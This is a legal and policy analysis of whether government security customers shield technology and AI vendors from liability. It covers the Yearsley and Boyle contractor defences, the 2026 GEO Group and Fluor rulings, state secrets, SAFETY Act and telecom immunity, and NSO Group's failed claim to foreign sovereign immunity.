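# Does serving government security customers shield AI vendors from accountability?

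## What accountability means here and how a state customer could weaken it

Police forces, intelligence services, border agencies and armed forces buy much of their technology from private companies. The products include spyware, facial recognition, licence plate readers, crime-prediction software and computerised weapons, and a growing share of them run on artificial intelligence. When one of these products harms somebody, the company that sold it (the vendor) often argues that it was only the supplier and that the public body that bought the product (the state customer) decided how to use it. This argument sometimes ends the matter, but at other times it doesn't help the vendor or makes its position worse.

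Two American lawsuits over military equipment had opposite outcomes. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the computerised Aegis air defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Relatives of some of the victims sued the United States for negligence and the companies that built Aegis for design defects. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of both sets of claims. The statute that lets people sue the US government makes an exception for combat, and the court applied that exception to the manufacturers too.

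3M, which supplied earplugs to the US military, also cited its military customer as a defense when users complained of a defective design and a failure to warn. Mondaq's *Federal Court Says I Can't Hear You to 3M Company's Efforts* reports that a federal court in Florida rejected this defense, so selling to the armed forces was not enough to protect the company. The relatives in *Koohi* had also complained of a manufacturer's design, so the type of complaint doesn't explain the different outcomes. Their case differed because the Navy had used the product in battle.

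### Four forms of accountability

Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, defined accountability fairly narrowly, and many later writers have adopted his definition. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he describes a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, the forum can question the actor and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats these as three successive steps, which is useful because a company can escape accountability at any of them. For example, a vendor might quietly settle a lawsuit without explaining its conduct, or testify at little risk before a committee that has no power over it.

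For a technology vendor, the forum may be a court. A person harmed by the product must find a law that covers the harm, show that the vendor and not only the user is responsible, and obtain the evidence. If they succeed, the court can award damages or order the company to stop. Flock Safety, the dominant American seller of automated licence plate readers, with cameras in more than 5,000 cities and towns, has faced 23 federal lawsuits, most of them from 2026, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*.

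Regulators can open an investigation without waiting for an injured person to sue. They can also demand documents and impose fines or bans, but only as far as their statute allows.

Legislatures and the public have weaker tools, such as hearings, press reports and requests for records. The consequences are slower and less certain, though a legislature can eventually change the law that the other forums apply.

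Finally, customers and investors can withdraw their money. In *Why Palantir's ImmigrationOS Endangers Democracy and the Rule of Law*, Sam Adler, a law student at Fordham University who has studied immigration technology, tells Hendrix (2026) that city councils in several parts of the United States have been trying to cancel or pause their licence plate reader contracts. When a vendor sells mainly to governments, however, the customer whose objections matter is the same body whose use of the product caused the complaint.

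### Five routes to weaker accountability

The most direct protection is a legal rule that blocks or defeats a claim. An immunity from suit spares the company the lawsuit, while with a defence to liability the company must still fight the case but can win it. American contractors rely on the *Yearsley* defence, for work that the federal government validly authorised and directed, and the *Boyle* defence, for state-law claims that conflict with a federal decision. The Israeli spyware maker NSO Group has claimed an immunity that belongs to foreign governments. Legislatures can also create new protection after a scandal. In 2008 Congress gave telephone companies immunity for helping the government gather intelligence, and an appeals court upheld the law three years later, as Claims Journal's *U.S. Court Upholds Telecom Immunity for Surveillance* (2011) reported.

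An exemption from a regulation works earlier, because the vendor never comes under the rule. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), which lets individuals sue private entities over the handling of their fingerprints and face data, does not apply to a contractor of a state agency or local government "when working for" that body. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court used the exemption to end a suit over a fingerprint time clock at Navy Pier in Chicago, according to Legal Newsline. In 2026 another panel read the clause more narrowly and ruled that holding a government contract gives no blanket immunity, according to Crowell & Moring's *Government Contractors, Take Note*. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, has made a related argument in Britain that its service to foreign police fell outside privacy law.

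Secrecy can protect a vendor even where the law gives it no special status. A security agency may withhold the material a plaintiff needs to prove a case or an auditor needs to inspect. The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court on national security grounds, and the loss of that evidence can end the case. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft*, a suit filed in 1992 over a Maverick missile, the company asked for dismissal partly because of this privilege, and the United States entered the case to seek dismissal as well. In civilian government the secrecy is more often commercial. *AI Systems as State Actors* (Crawford and Schultz, 2019) names vendors' trade secret objections as one of two main obstacles to public scrutiny of government AI. It also cites research on local governments that held few records about their own algorithms, sometimes because contractors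 had never handed them over.

A state customer can also draw blame away from the vendor, because most of these products need an official to operate them. A deputy in Oklahoma searched Flock's database without a warrant, apparently because a car had a California plate, and got back a month of the driver's movements. Judge Sara Hill threw out the deputy's evidence in October 2026. The next month, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama refused a similar request to exclude evidence and called Hill's reasoning unpersuasive (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The judges disagreed about the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches by the government, but both were judging an officer's search in a criminal case, and neither ruling would have made Flock pay damages.

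California drivers suing Flock allege in *Javorsky v. Flock* (2026) that the company disclaims responsibility for the unlawful sharing of their data and blames its customers. Flock replied, in a public statement carried by Courthouse News, that it is committed to helping agencies use its technology responsibly and within the law. Crawford and Schultz found that state governments, when challenged, tended to blame the technology, arguing that they could not answer for a system they did not understand. When the vendor blames the agency and the agency blames the software, a person with a good complaint may find nobody to bring it against. Crawford and Schultz propose that courts treat some AI vendors as state actors, meaning private parties whom the Constitution binds as if they were the government. They argue that an AI vendor, unlike the seller of a word processor, supplies the reasoning behind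 an official decision. Courts already treat a private party as a state actor when it performs a function that traditionally belongs only to the state, acts under state compulsion, or acts jointly with the government.

Political dependence is the hardest route to detect. An overseer that relies on a product, or that publicly defended buying it, harms its own interests by punishing the vendor. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham and Adler's co-author, told Hendrix that when the city council in Troy, New York, declined to renew its Flock licence, the mayor declared a state of emergency to keep the cameras running. Sharma added that by then a city may have laid off the staff who used to do the work. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the same dependence at the federal level, where the Defense Department's political leaders and its contractors have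 long shaped policy together, often at the expense of career officials.

### Why a state customer might bring more scrutiny

Someone could accept all of this and still think the vendor is the wrong target. Elected governments decide when to fight and whom to police, and they answer to legislatures and voters for those decisions. A jury that makes the supplier pay is indirectly judging the government's decision. Reinhardt gave three reasons for keeping ordinary injury law away from combat. First, Congress did not want soldiers to hesitate in battle over lawsuits. Second, war harms countless innocent people, so it would make little sense to compensate only those harmed by negligence. Third, few Americans would want to punish service members for what they did to protect their own lives.

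These are good reasons for protecting a ship's crew, but they apply less well to a manufacturer. Nobody in a design office works under fire, and the prospect of liability might usefully make designers more careful. One counterargument is that suppliers who fear lawsuits will raise their prices or refuse the work, and the public will bear the cost.

The effect on accountability depends largely on whether responsibility moves to the government or disappears. It moved at least partly in the telephone surveillance litigation, where the appeals court that upheld the companies' immunity also revived a separate lawsuit against the government, according to Claims Journal. In *Koohi*, the combat exception protected both the Navy and the manufacturers, so the relatives had nobody left to sue.

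State customers also have obligations that private buyers do not. Their spending is open to audit, their officials can face legislative hearings, and in many places the public has a right to their records. When Washington municipalities tried to keep Flock data secret, the Skagit County Superior Court ruled that the camera images were public records even though a private company stored them, a decision welcomed by the digital rights group EFF. A shopping centre with the same cameras would have had no duty to release its images. Tech Policy Press' *Want Accountable AI in Government* calls procurement one of the few levers governments have over AI vendors in the absence of federal regulation.

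Officials often don't use the power they have as buyers. Kim and Kesari (2026), in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, analysed thousands of state AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah and report that such contracts overwhelmingly lack terms on transparency, fairness and accountability. Elections also have a timing problem. Tech Policy Press' *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI* points out that residents complain to their representatives once they see a system's results, long after its designers and the officials who authorised it have set its priorities. The opposing view is right that public buyers have tools which private buyers lack, but whether they use them varies from one agency to the next.

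### Three questions for each case

It matters whether the vendor invoked its state customer, because some companies win or lose for reasons unrelated to whom they serve, and those cases are weak evidence either way. But a vendor may also benefit from having a state customer without invoking it. Many opponents of licence plate readers sue the city and leave the company out. One such suit was against Norfolk, Virginia, so the vendor, Flock, did not have to defend itself. The court ruled for the city in 2026, according to Law Street Media.

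When a vendor wins, we still have to check whether the decision-maker accepted the argument, because vendors tend to plead several at once. The lawsuits against CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, are a reason for caution. In an opinion by Judge Silberman (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington barred Iraqi detainees' claims against CACI and another contractor, Titan, because the claims conflicted with federal interests in wartime. The Supreme Court ended that rule in an April 2026 decision, which FBT Gibbons' *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield* explains.

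Other detainees had sued CACI in Virginia in 2008. Their lawyers at the Center for Constitutional Rights say there were more than twenty motions to dismiss before a jury found the company liable in November 2024. A second appeals court upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026 (Just Security, *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*). CACI had argued that it shared in the government's immunity, but the court doubted that the government had ever authorised the conduct (Security Management, *Legal Report April 2026*, 2026). CACI denies any part in wrongdoing at the prison.

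The same judges then overturned the verdict on 28 August. *4th Circuit Appellate Court Overturns $42 Million Abu Ghraib Jury Verdict* (Zagaris, 2026) links the reversal to a Supreme Court ruling in June that narrowed the power of federal courts to hear claims under international law. CACI won after its argument about its customer had failed, so it would be wrong to count the case as a win for that argument.

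The most important question is whether a vendor with private customers would have fared differently, and usually nobody can observe the answer. A few situations come close. Clearview told an American judge that it had dropped its non-government subscribers and that this made it a government contractor with less exposure to lawsuits, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview wants U.S. judge to rethink her decision*. A single product can also have both government and non-government users. US law shields suppliers from some patent suits when the use is for the government, and an article in War on the Rocks imagines one autonomous surveillance system that guards a military base and also manages civilian disaster relief. Its maker might be protected only for the first use. No newer defence company has yet faced exactly that kind of patent suit. Other cases require a judgement about how the same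 law would treat an ordinary seller.

### What the public record leaves out

Even careful answers to these questions cannot give a success rate, because the known cases are only those that became public. If a state customer's secrecy works completely, there is no lawsuit, hearing or news story, and the case is never counted. Cases also go uncounted when a lawyer expects an immunity defence and advises a would-be plaintiff not to sue. Both omissions make state customers look less protective than they are. There is probably some distortion in the other direction too, because reporters and legislators pursue the worst scandals, and vendors involved in those are more likely than most to face consequences.

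The gap is wider for some products than for others. Drivers can see Flock's cameras beside public roads and activists can map them, which may partly explain why the company faces so many lawsuits. Software used inside an agency is harder for outsiders to detect. Crawford and Schultz wrote in 2019 that nobody had a comprehensive map of government AI in the United States, or even an agreed method for making one. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, has had to piece together the data company Palantir's role from journalism, company disclosures and agency documents, and acknowledges that the extent of that role is hard to know.

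Sharma tells Hendrix that almost everything the public has learned about current immigration enforcement, especially the most alarming parts, came from unauthorised leaks and whistleblowers. Sharma also expects automation to remove the officials who might have leaked.

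## Contractor defences in American law: GEO Group, Fluor and the statutes

American courts developed their rules on government contractors in cases about dikes, helicopters and prisons. The same rules apply to a company that sells targeting software to the army or a database to the immigration service. The two that matter most are the *Yearsley* and *Boyle* defences, and the Supreme Court read both narrowly in 2026.

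### River dikes and helicopter hatches

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a family sued a construction company that the federal government had hired to redirect the Missouri River and make it easier to navigate. The company had built dikes where its contract required, and the river had washed away almost 100 acres of the family's farm, as expected. The Supreme Court ruled for the company. It reasoned that a contractor acting as the government's agent is liable only if it exceeds its authority or if the government had no valid authority to give. The government had the legal power to flood the land and had passed that power to the company by contract, and the company had stayed within it. The family could still seek compensation from the government.

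The *Boyle* defence, which concerns products, comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in a training exercise off Virginia, and his father sued the manufacturer under state law, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The federal contract required a hatch that opened outward, so the manufacturer could not have met both the contract and the state-law duty the father claimed. The Supreme Court held that federal law can displace, or preempt, state law in such a case.

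In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the Court reviewed its reasoning in *Boyle*. Liability under federal procurement contracts is a "uniquely federal" concern, but state law gives way only where it conflicts significantly with a federal policy or interest. To identify the conflict, the justices in *Boyle* turned to the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for injuries. The act keeps the government immune for its officials' discretionary choices, such as the choice of a helicopter design. If juries could make the manufacturer pay for that choice, the government would eventually bear the cost of a decision that Congress had protected.

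The resulting test has three parts. The United States must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. Without the duty to warn, a manufacturer would have a reason to keep quiet about a defect until the government had approved the specifications.

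*Boyle* contains the limits that matter most to technology companies. State law generally still applies if the government bought a stock model, or if its specifications did not cover the feature that caused the harm. In the Court's example, the government specifies only the cooling capacity of an air conditioner. The manufacturer can deliver that capacity and also fit a safety feature that state law requires, so the contract and state law do not conflict. A licence plate reader that a company sells in the same form to thousands of towns looks more like the air conditioner than the helicopter in *Boyle*.

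Both defences also require a decision by the federal government. A vendor whose customers are city police departments generally has to rely on other protections, such as the Illinois exemption for contractors of state and local bodies.

### GEO Group and the right to avoid a trial

GEO Group runs a private immigration detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Alejandro Menocal, whom ICE held there in 2014, sued soon afterwards on behalf of the centre's detainees. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the suit challenged two policies that lowered GEO's labour costs. One made detainees clean the common areas without pay, under threat of penalties of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking and laundry. Menocal argued that the unpaid cleaning broke a federal ban on forced labour and that the $1-a-day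 pay unjustly enriched the company under Colorado law. Atkinson (2026), in *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case*, puts the two classes of plaintiffs at about 60,000 people.

GEO argued that ICE had authorised and directed both policies through its contract, so *Yearsley* required dismissal. The trial judge disagreed, finding nothing in the contract directing GEO to adopt the policies and concluding that the company had "far exceeded its contractual obligations" by developing them on its own. GEO appealed immediately, before any trial.

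American defendants usually have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal. Courts make an exception for some immunities from suit, because a right not to stand trial is lost once the trial has taken place. GEO therefore argued that *Yearsley* gave it "derivative sovereign immunity", meaning that it shared the government's own immunity. On 25 February 2026, in *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal*, all nine Supreme Court justices rejected the immediate appeal. Justice Kagan, writing for seven of them, explained that a contractor who invokes *Yearsley* is arguing that it followed a lawful instruction and so did nothing wrong, which is an ordinary defence to liability. An immunity would protect the defendant even if it had broken the law, and the government's immunity does not pass to its contractors.

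Justice Alito agreed with the result but thought Kagan's dividing line too simple. Courts treat the "qualified immunity" of police officers and other officials as an immunity from suit, even though it often depends on whether they broke the law. Alito preferred to ask whether an early appeal would protect some important public interest, and found that contractors' cases did not need one. On either approach, GEO has to go through the trial court first, though it can raise *Yearsley* again on appeal if it loses there.

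The trial judge ruled against GEO in 2022, and the company then spent more than three years litigating whether it could appeal before trial, while the detainees, who had sued in 2014, still had no trial. Eight federal appeals courts had split on whether to allow such appeals, and by GEO's count five refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *High Court Review of Detainee Wage Case Threatens Legal Strategy* (2025). In the other circuits, a contractor with a weak defence could still appeal to delay the trial. The Supreme Court's ruling removed that option nationwide. Sacilotto, Walsh and Obermeier (2026), in *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation*, expect the ruling to change how contractors budget for lawsuits and price their bids, and they raise the possibility that its reasoning will reach *Boyle* too. The ruling also hurts contractors with good defences, which may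 have to pay for a full trial before an appeals court corrects a mistaken decision.

The US government, GEO's customer, filed a brief supporting the detainees on the immunity question. Washington State had also sued GEO in 2017 for paying detainees less than the state minimum wage, and a federal appeals court has upheld the judgment against GEO, according to *Legal Accountability for Private Prison Companies Operating ICE Detention Facilities* (2026). AP's *Supreme Court rules against private prison firm facing forced-work suit* reports that GEO was told to pay more than $23 million in a Washington case.

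### Fluor and the bombing at Bagram

In *Hencely* the federal government sided with the contractor. On Veterans Day 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative who worked at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, walked in a suicide vest towards the start of a five-kilometre race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated the vest. The blast killed five people and wounded seventeen, including Hencely, who was left permanently disabled.

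Nayeb had the job because of an army policy called "Afghan First", which required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible. The army knew of his past involvement with the Taliban and cleared him anyway. Fluor ran services on the base, and one of its subcontractors then hired him. Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their work sites and to keep them in constant view. An army investigation found that Fluor had instead relied on a sign-out sheet kept by another Afghan employee, so Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour. He had built the bomb with borrowed tools that he did not need for his work. The army named Fluor's lack of supervision as the primary contributing factor.

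Hencely could not sue the army, so he sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the claims under a doctrine called "battlefield preemption". The doctrine started from the combat exception that shielded the Navy in *Koohi*. The appeals court inferred that Congress also wanted to keep state injury law away from any contractor working within the military's combat operations. On that view, Fluor's alleged disobedience of the military made no difference.

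On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected the doctrine by six votes to three. Justice Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision expressly barred the suit and that the combat exception does not itself apply to contractors. *Boyle* did not bar the suit either, because it protects a contractor only when the government "directed a contractor to do the very thing" in dispute. The army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told it to leave one unsupervised for an hour. Fluor could have obeyed both its contract and South Carolina law by supervising him.

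Thomas also drew on older cases. In 1804 the Court held a navy captain personally liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he was following orders, because the orders exceeded the president's legal authority. During the Second World War the Court let Pennsylvania apply its milk prices to a dairy that supplied an army base. Fluor also had little reason to be surprised, because in 2008 the Defense Department had warned contractors not to expect the sovereignty of the United States to shield them from accountability for their own actions.

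Justice Alito, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, thought the majority had missed what the trial would be about. Fluor planned to blame the army for letting Nayeb onto the base. Its lawyers might demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and a South Carolina jury might have to decide whether "Afghan First" was a reasonable wartime policy. Contractors who fear such a trial may also start weighing a commander's instructions against how a court might rule years later.

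This worry is partly justified, and the majority did not fully answer it. Thomas replied that the appeals court itself had concluded that Hencely's claims could be resolved without judging military decisions. That is true, but Fluor's defence might still require judging them. Still, a rule that barred every such suit would let a contractor escape liability by threatening to make its customer's conduct an issue at trial, even where the customer's own investigators had already blamed the contractor. Judges can limit evidence and the government can protect its secrets without every case being dismissed at the outset.

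The dissent also pointed out one way a government customer can leave a vendor worse off. Under South Carolina law, two wrongdoers can each owe the full compensation. Because the army is immune, Fluor might have to pay for the army's share of the fault as well as its own. A supplier to a private company could at least try to make the customer contribute.

*Hencely* leaves contractors some room for a defence in combat cases. Even if a federal interest in military operations can displace state law, it does so only if the disputed conduct can reasonably be treated as the military's own decision and state law conflicts with that decision. A naval crew's firing of a missile would probably qualify. But the companies that built the Aegis system in *Koohi* would today have to prove more about their design than that the Navy had used it in battle.

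### A different courtroom, and a question for Congress

Contractors did win a Supreme Court ruling that spring in *Chevron USA Inc. v. Plaquemines Parish, Louisiana* (2026), which Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026) groups with the GEO and Fluor rulings. Louisiana parishes had sued oil companies in state court over damage to the coast. Chevron wanted to move one suit to federal court, citing its contracts to supply aviation fuel in the Second World War, and the justices allowed it. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Widens Federal Officer Removal Path In Louisiana Coastal Case* (2026) explains that a company need only show that the suit has more than a tenuous connection with its federal work. It does not have to prove that the government required the conduct.

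A vendor can therefore use a federal contract to move a case to federal court on much weaker evidence than it needs to defeat the claim. Freshfields expects federal judges to give federal interests more weight, but it also expects more suits to reach discovery, the costly stage at which each side must hand over documents. A judge can seldom tell from the complaint alone whether the government directed a particular act, because that usually depends on the contract and on what happened in the field.

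Congress could restore the protection that Fluor lost. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), published in August, sets out the options: lawmakers could protect contractors in combat even when they breach their contracts, write the Court's present rule into a statute, narrow the protection further, or leave the matter to judges. It cites an existing law for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme as a model, but identifies no pending bill.

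### An invented case: software that mistakes a truck for a launcher

In a hypothetical case, an army buys software that examines drone video and scores each vehicle from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembles a rocket launcher. The contract requires an alert at 0.90 or above. The vendor reports from its tests that about 10 in every 1,000 civilian trucks will wrongly trigger an alert at this setting, and 40 would at 0.80. The army accepts the 0.90 setting. Later the software flags an American aid worker's truck, soldiers fire on it, and the aid worker sues the vendor under state law.

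Suppose the truck scored 0.93 and the aid worker argues that the threshold was too low. The vendor has a strong *Boyle* defence because the army approved a precise number, the software conformed to it, and the vendor disclosed the error rate. *Yearsley* also supports the vendor if the army validly directed the setting. If the aid worker instead argues that the vendor trained the software on too few pictures of aid vehicles, and the contract did not cover training pictures, the claim resembles the one about the air conditioner and the defence is much weaker.

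Suppose that the vendor, worried about missed launchers, had lowered the threshold to 0.80 in an update without asking the army, and that the truck scored 0.85. The software would no longer have conformed to the specification, and the vendor would have exceeded its authority. After *Hencely*, it would not help the vendor that the shooting took place in a war zone, and after *GEO*, the vendor could not appeal before trial if the judge rejected its *Yearsley* defence. The aid worker would still have to prove the rest of the case. If the truck had scored 0.93, it would have triggered an alert under the army's setting too, and the unauthorised change would have made no difference. The vendor would also argue that a soldier, not the software, decided to shoot.

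A threshold is easier to deal with because it can be written into a contract, but most of what a learned model does has no equivalent contract term. Engineers train a model to tell a truck from a launcher by showing it examples and adjusting millions or billions of numerical settings until its answers improve. A buyer can specify the accuracy it wants, much as it can specify cooling capacity. But often neither side chose or even knew about the particular pattern that led to a mistake, so it is hard to say that the government approved it.

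The other two parts of the test also fit AI systems badly. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes the Defense Department's need to modify and upgrade AI systems after delivery, sometimes without the original contractor. A court would therefore have to establish which version caused the harm, who had changed it and whether anybody had approved the change. A supplier must disclose only the dangers it knows about, so one that tests less may have less to disclose. The army could reduce these problems by testing a fixed version under stated conditions, approving it in writing and requiring approval for each update. That would give the vendor a better defence and leave a clearer record of the army's own responsibility.

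### When the evidence is secret

The aid worker's case would depend on the logs that recorded the truck's score and the software version. Those logs might well be classified, and the government could then invoke the state secrets privilege. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces the privilege through two main lines of Supreme Court precedent. Under *Totten v. United States* (1876), courts cannot hear a case if its subject is a state secret that a trial would inevitably expose. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the government can keep particular evidence out, and the case continues if the parties can proceed without it. Judges sometimes dismiss the suit because they conclude that the parties can't, or that a company could not fairly defend itself without the secret material.

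Only the government can claim the state secrets privilege, so a vendor depends on its customer being willing to step in. The government rarely does this in disputes between private parties, but the effect can be decisive. Crowell's *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017) describes the government's request to dismiss a $69 million suit against the contractor AECOM. Preston and Shipley's *Defending State Law Claims That Implicate National Security* (2023) recounts a contract dispute in Virginia in which two cabinet-level officials gave sworn statements in favour of dismissal. The plaintiff dropped the case after months of litigation.

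The state secrets privilege does not end every suit in which the government invokes it. In 2005 an appeals court held that the privilege did not automatically defeat a claim that the technology company Lucent had misused trade secrets, although some of the same work was secret, according to Mondaq's *State Secrets Privilege Does Not Necessarily Preclude Inquiry Into Alleged Trade Secret*. How far judges must go before dismissing a case is still unsettled. In 2026 the Supreme Court threw out an appeals court's ruling on the privilege and sent the dispute back because of new facts, without answering the government's legal question, according to Bloomberg Government's *US High Court Tosses Ninth Circuit Ruling in State-Secrets Case*.

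In patent law, secrecy can block a remedy that Congress deliberately preserved. When a contractor uses a patented invention for the government and with its consent, a statute, section 1498, requires the patent owner to sue the United States instead of the contractor. Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Clarifies Patent Risk Boundaries in Government Sponsored R and D* (2026) compares this to the government taking private property and paying for it. Crouch (2026), in *Patent Suit Over NASA’s Mars Helicopter Blocked by Government Contractor Immunity*, describes a recent case in which the statute protected a contractor. The contractor avoids liability, but the owner can still recover "reasonable and entire compensation" from the government.

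That substitute is less useful if the government can then keep the evidence secret. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that in 2026 the government used the state secrets privilege to defeat a suit over a patent and copyrighted material for object-based identification software. Because the defendant was the government, the case does not prove that the privilege would have protected a private vendor. But the technology is similar to the software in the invented example, and the owner lost without a ruling on whether anyone had copied it.

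### Protection that Congress has granted

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, companies told Congress that they might not sell security products if one failure could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the SAFETY Act of 2002, which lets the Department of Homeland Security review an anti-terrorism product and grant its seller one of two levels of protection. Designation caps the seller's liability for claims arising from a terrorist attack at a set amount of insurance and rules out punitive damages. Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. A plaintiff can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in the information it gave the department.

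The presumption is more generous than *Boyle*. A court applying it does not ask whether the government wrote or approved a detailed design. It also covers sales to private customers, so a company that supplies a stadium can have the defence without a government contract.

Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools, hospitals and stadiums, has advertised a SAFETY Act designation. The designation did not prevent the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer regulator, from accusing Evolv in November 2024 of claiming without adequate support that its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. According to the complaint, one scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing at a school. Evolv settled without paying a fine, but it was barred from making unsupported claims and had to give certain schools the chance to cancel their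 contracts. The two regimes hardly overlap, since the SAFETY Act concerns lawsuits after terrorist attacks and the commission was policing advertising to protect customers that included public bodies.

The immunity that Congress gave telephone companies in 2008 went further and applied retroactively. Customers had sued AT&T and others for helping the government monitor communications without warrants after the 2001 attacks. Under the new law, a judge had to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written government assurance that the programme was lawful, or had not provided the alleged help. The judge could review the certification in secret and could not reveal which ground applied, so customers might lose without learning whether their company had taken part.

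Unlike a contractor relying on *Yearsley*, the companies did not have to show that the surveillance had been legal. They needed only the certificate, which their customer, the government, controlled. When an appeals court upheld the immunity, it also revived the separate suit against the government, but that suit failed in 2019 after a judge ruled that the plaintiffs could not establish their right to sue without secret evidence.

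### A liability that comes with the government's money

Selling to the government also exposes a company to the False Claims Act, which purely private businesses don't face. The Act dates from the Civil War, when suppliers cheated the Union army. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. Employees and other insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what they recover.

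The vendor in the invented example might also be liable under this law if it secretly lowered the threshold and then billed the army as if the software met the specification, even if nobody had been hurt. In a similar case, Cisco paid $8.6 million in 2019 to settle allegations, first brought by a whistleblower, that it had sold federal and state agencies video surveillance software with a known security flaw.

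A whistleblower's suit still depends heavily on the government customer's attitude. The government can ask a court to dismiss the suit over the whistleblower's objection. Since a 2016 ruling, an agency that keeps paying in full after it learns of a breach also gives the company strong evidence that the breach was not important enough to make it liable. The whistleblower provision itself faces a constitutional challenge, which Law360's *The GEO Group, Inc., Petitioner v. Alejandro Menocal, et al* listed in July 2025 among the disputes to watch. An agency may have its own reasons to avoid a public fight over a bad purchase. Wang's *Invoking ‘State Secrets’* describes a contractor who tricked the US government into paying millions of dollars for counterterrorism technology that was apparently fake. When the contractor faced lawsuits, the government invoked the privilege to keep evidence out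 of court.

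## NSO Group: spyware and the claim to a government's immunity

Fluor and GEO Group relied on instructions from their own government. The Israeli spyware maker NSO Group went further and asked an American court to grant it the immunity from suit that foreign governments have. WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, had sued NSO in October 2019 for sending spyware to about 1,400 phones and other devices.

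The spyware, Pegasus, lets its operator secretly control a phone. The operator can read messages, copy contacts, track the owner's location and switch on the microphone or camera. NSO says that it licenses Pegasus only to governments, for law enforcement and national security, and that those governments run the software themselves. In court it named Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates and Mexico among its customers. WhatsApp disputed that all the customers were governments.

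### How Pegasus reached the phones

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them, but the messages travel through its servers. One kind of server connects two users and another passes data between them. Judge Phyllis Hamilton's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) describes how NSO exploited these servers. NSO reverse-engineered the WhatsApp app and built a modified version. Signals from this version made a target's phone send back details of its operating system and memory, which an ordinary user could not have obtained. The operator could use those details to send files that installed Pegasus without the phone's owner clicking on anything. Pegasus then copied information from the phone itself, where encryption in transit no longer protects a message.

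When WhatsApp closed the gap, NSO redesigned Pegasus to get around the fix. WhatsApp's lawyers counted three such methods and told the court that NSO had continued even after being sued.

### The immunity argument

NSO based its argument on the rule that American courts generally will not hear a suit against a foreign official over official acts. Judges developed this rule as common law, and in *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010) the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the statute on suits against foreign states, does not govern the immunity of individual officials. NSO argued that it deserved the same protection as an official because it had acted as an agent of foreign governments in law enforcement, which is inherently governmental work. It read the statute as covering only state-owned companies and leaving judges free to apply common law to private ones.

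Judge Hamilton rejected NSO's claim to immunity in 2020 because a judgment against NSO would not enforce a rule of law against any foreign state. NSO appealed at once. A foreign state's immunity protects it from being sued at all, so the appeals court heard the appeal before trial. The Supreme Court refused GEO this kind of early appeal in 2026.

In November 2021 the appeals court ruled against NSO on broader grounds. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies*, Judge Forrest (2021) held that the statute alone determines which organisations share a foreign state's immunity. The statute's definition of a foreign state includes a company that is an organ of the state or majority-owned by it. NSO met neither condition and did not claim to. Forrest concluded that a private company outside the definition cannot claim immunity under common law either.

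Forrest reasoned that Congress had expressly considered companies when it wrote its broad definition, so the omission of private ones looked deliberate. The statute also denies governments immunity when they engage in commerce, so if NSO were right, a private supplier could keep its immunity for commercial conduct that a government would have to defend in court. *Samantar* did not help NSO because it concerned individuals. Forrest also found no case in which the State Department, which used to take the lead in deciding such questions, had recommended this immunity for a foreign private corporation.

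NSO's position has some merit. A country with skilled programmers can build spyware inside its own intelligence service and claim immunity for the service, while a country that has to buy the same tool leaves its supplier open to lawsuits. But courts grant this immunity as a courtesy between equal states, and NSO was a business selling licences to several of them. The ruling makes ownership important, because a spyware maker majority-owned by a government would fall within the definition, although a plaintiff could still argue that its sales were commercial.

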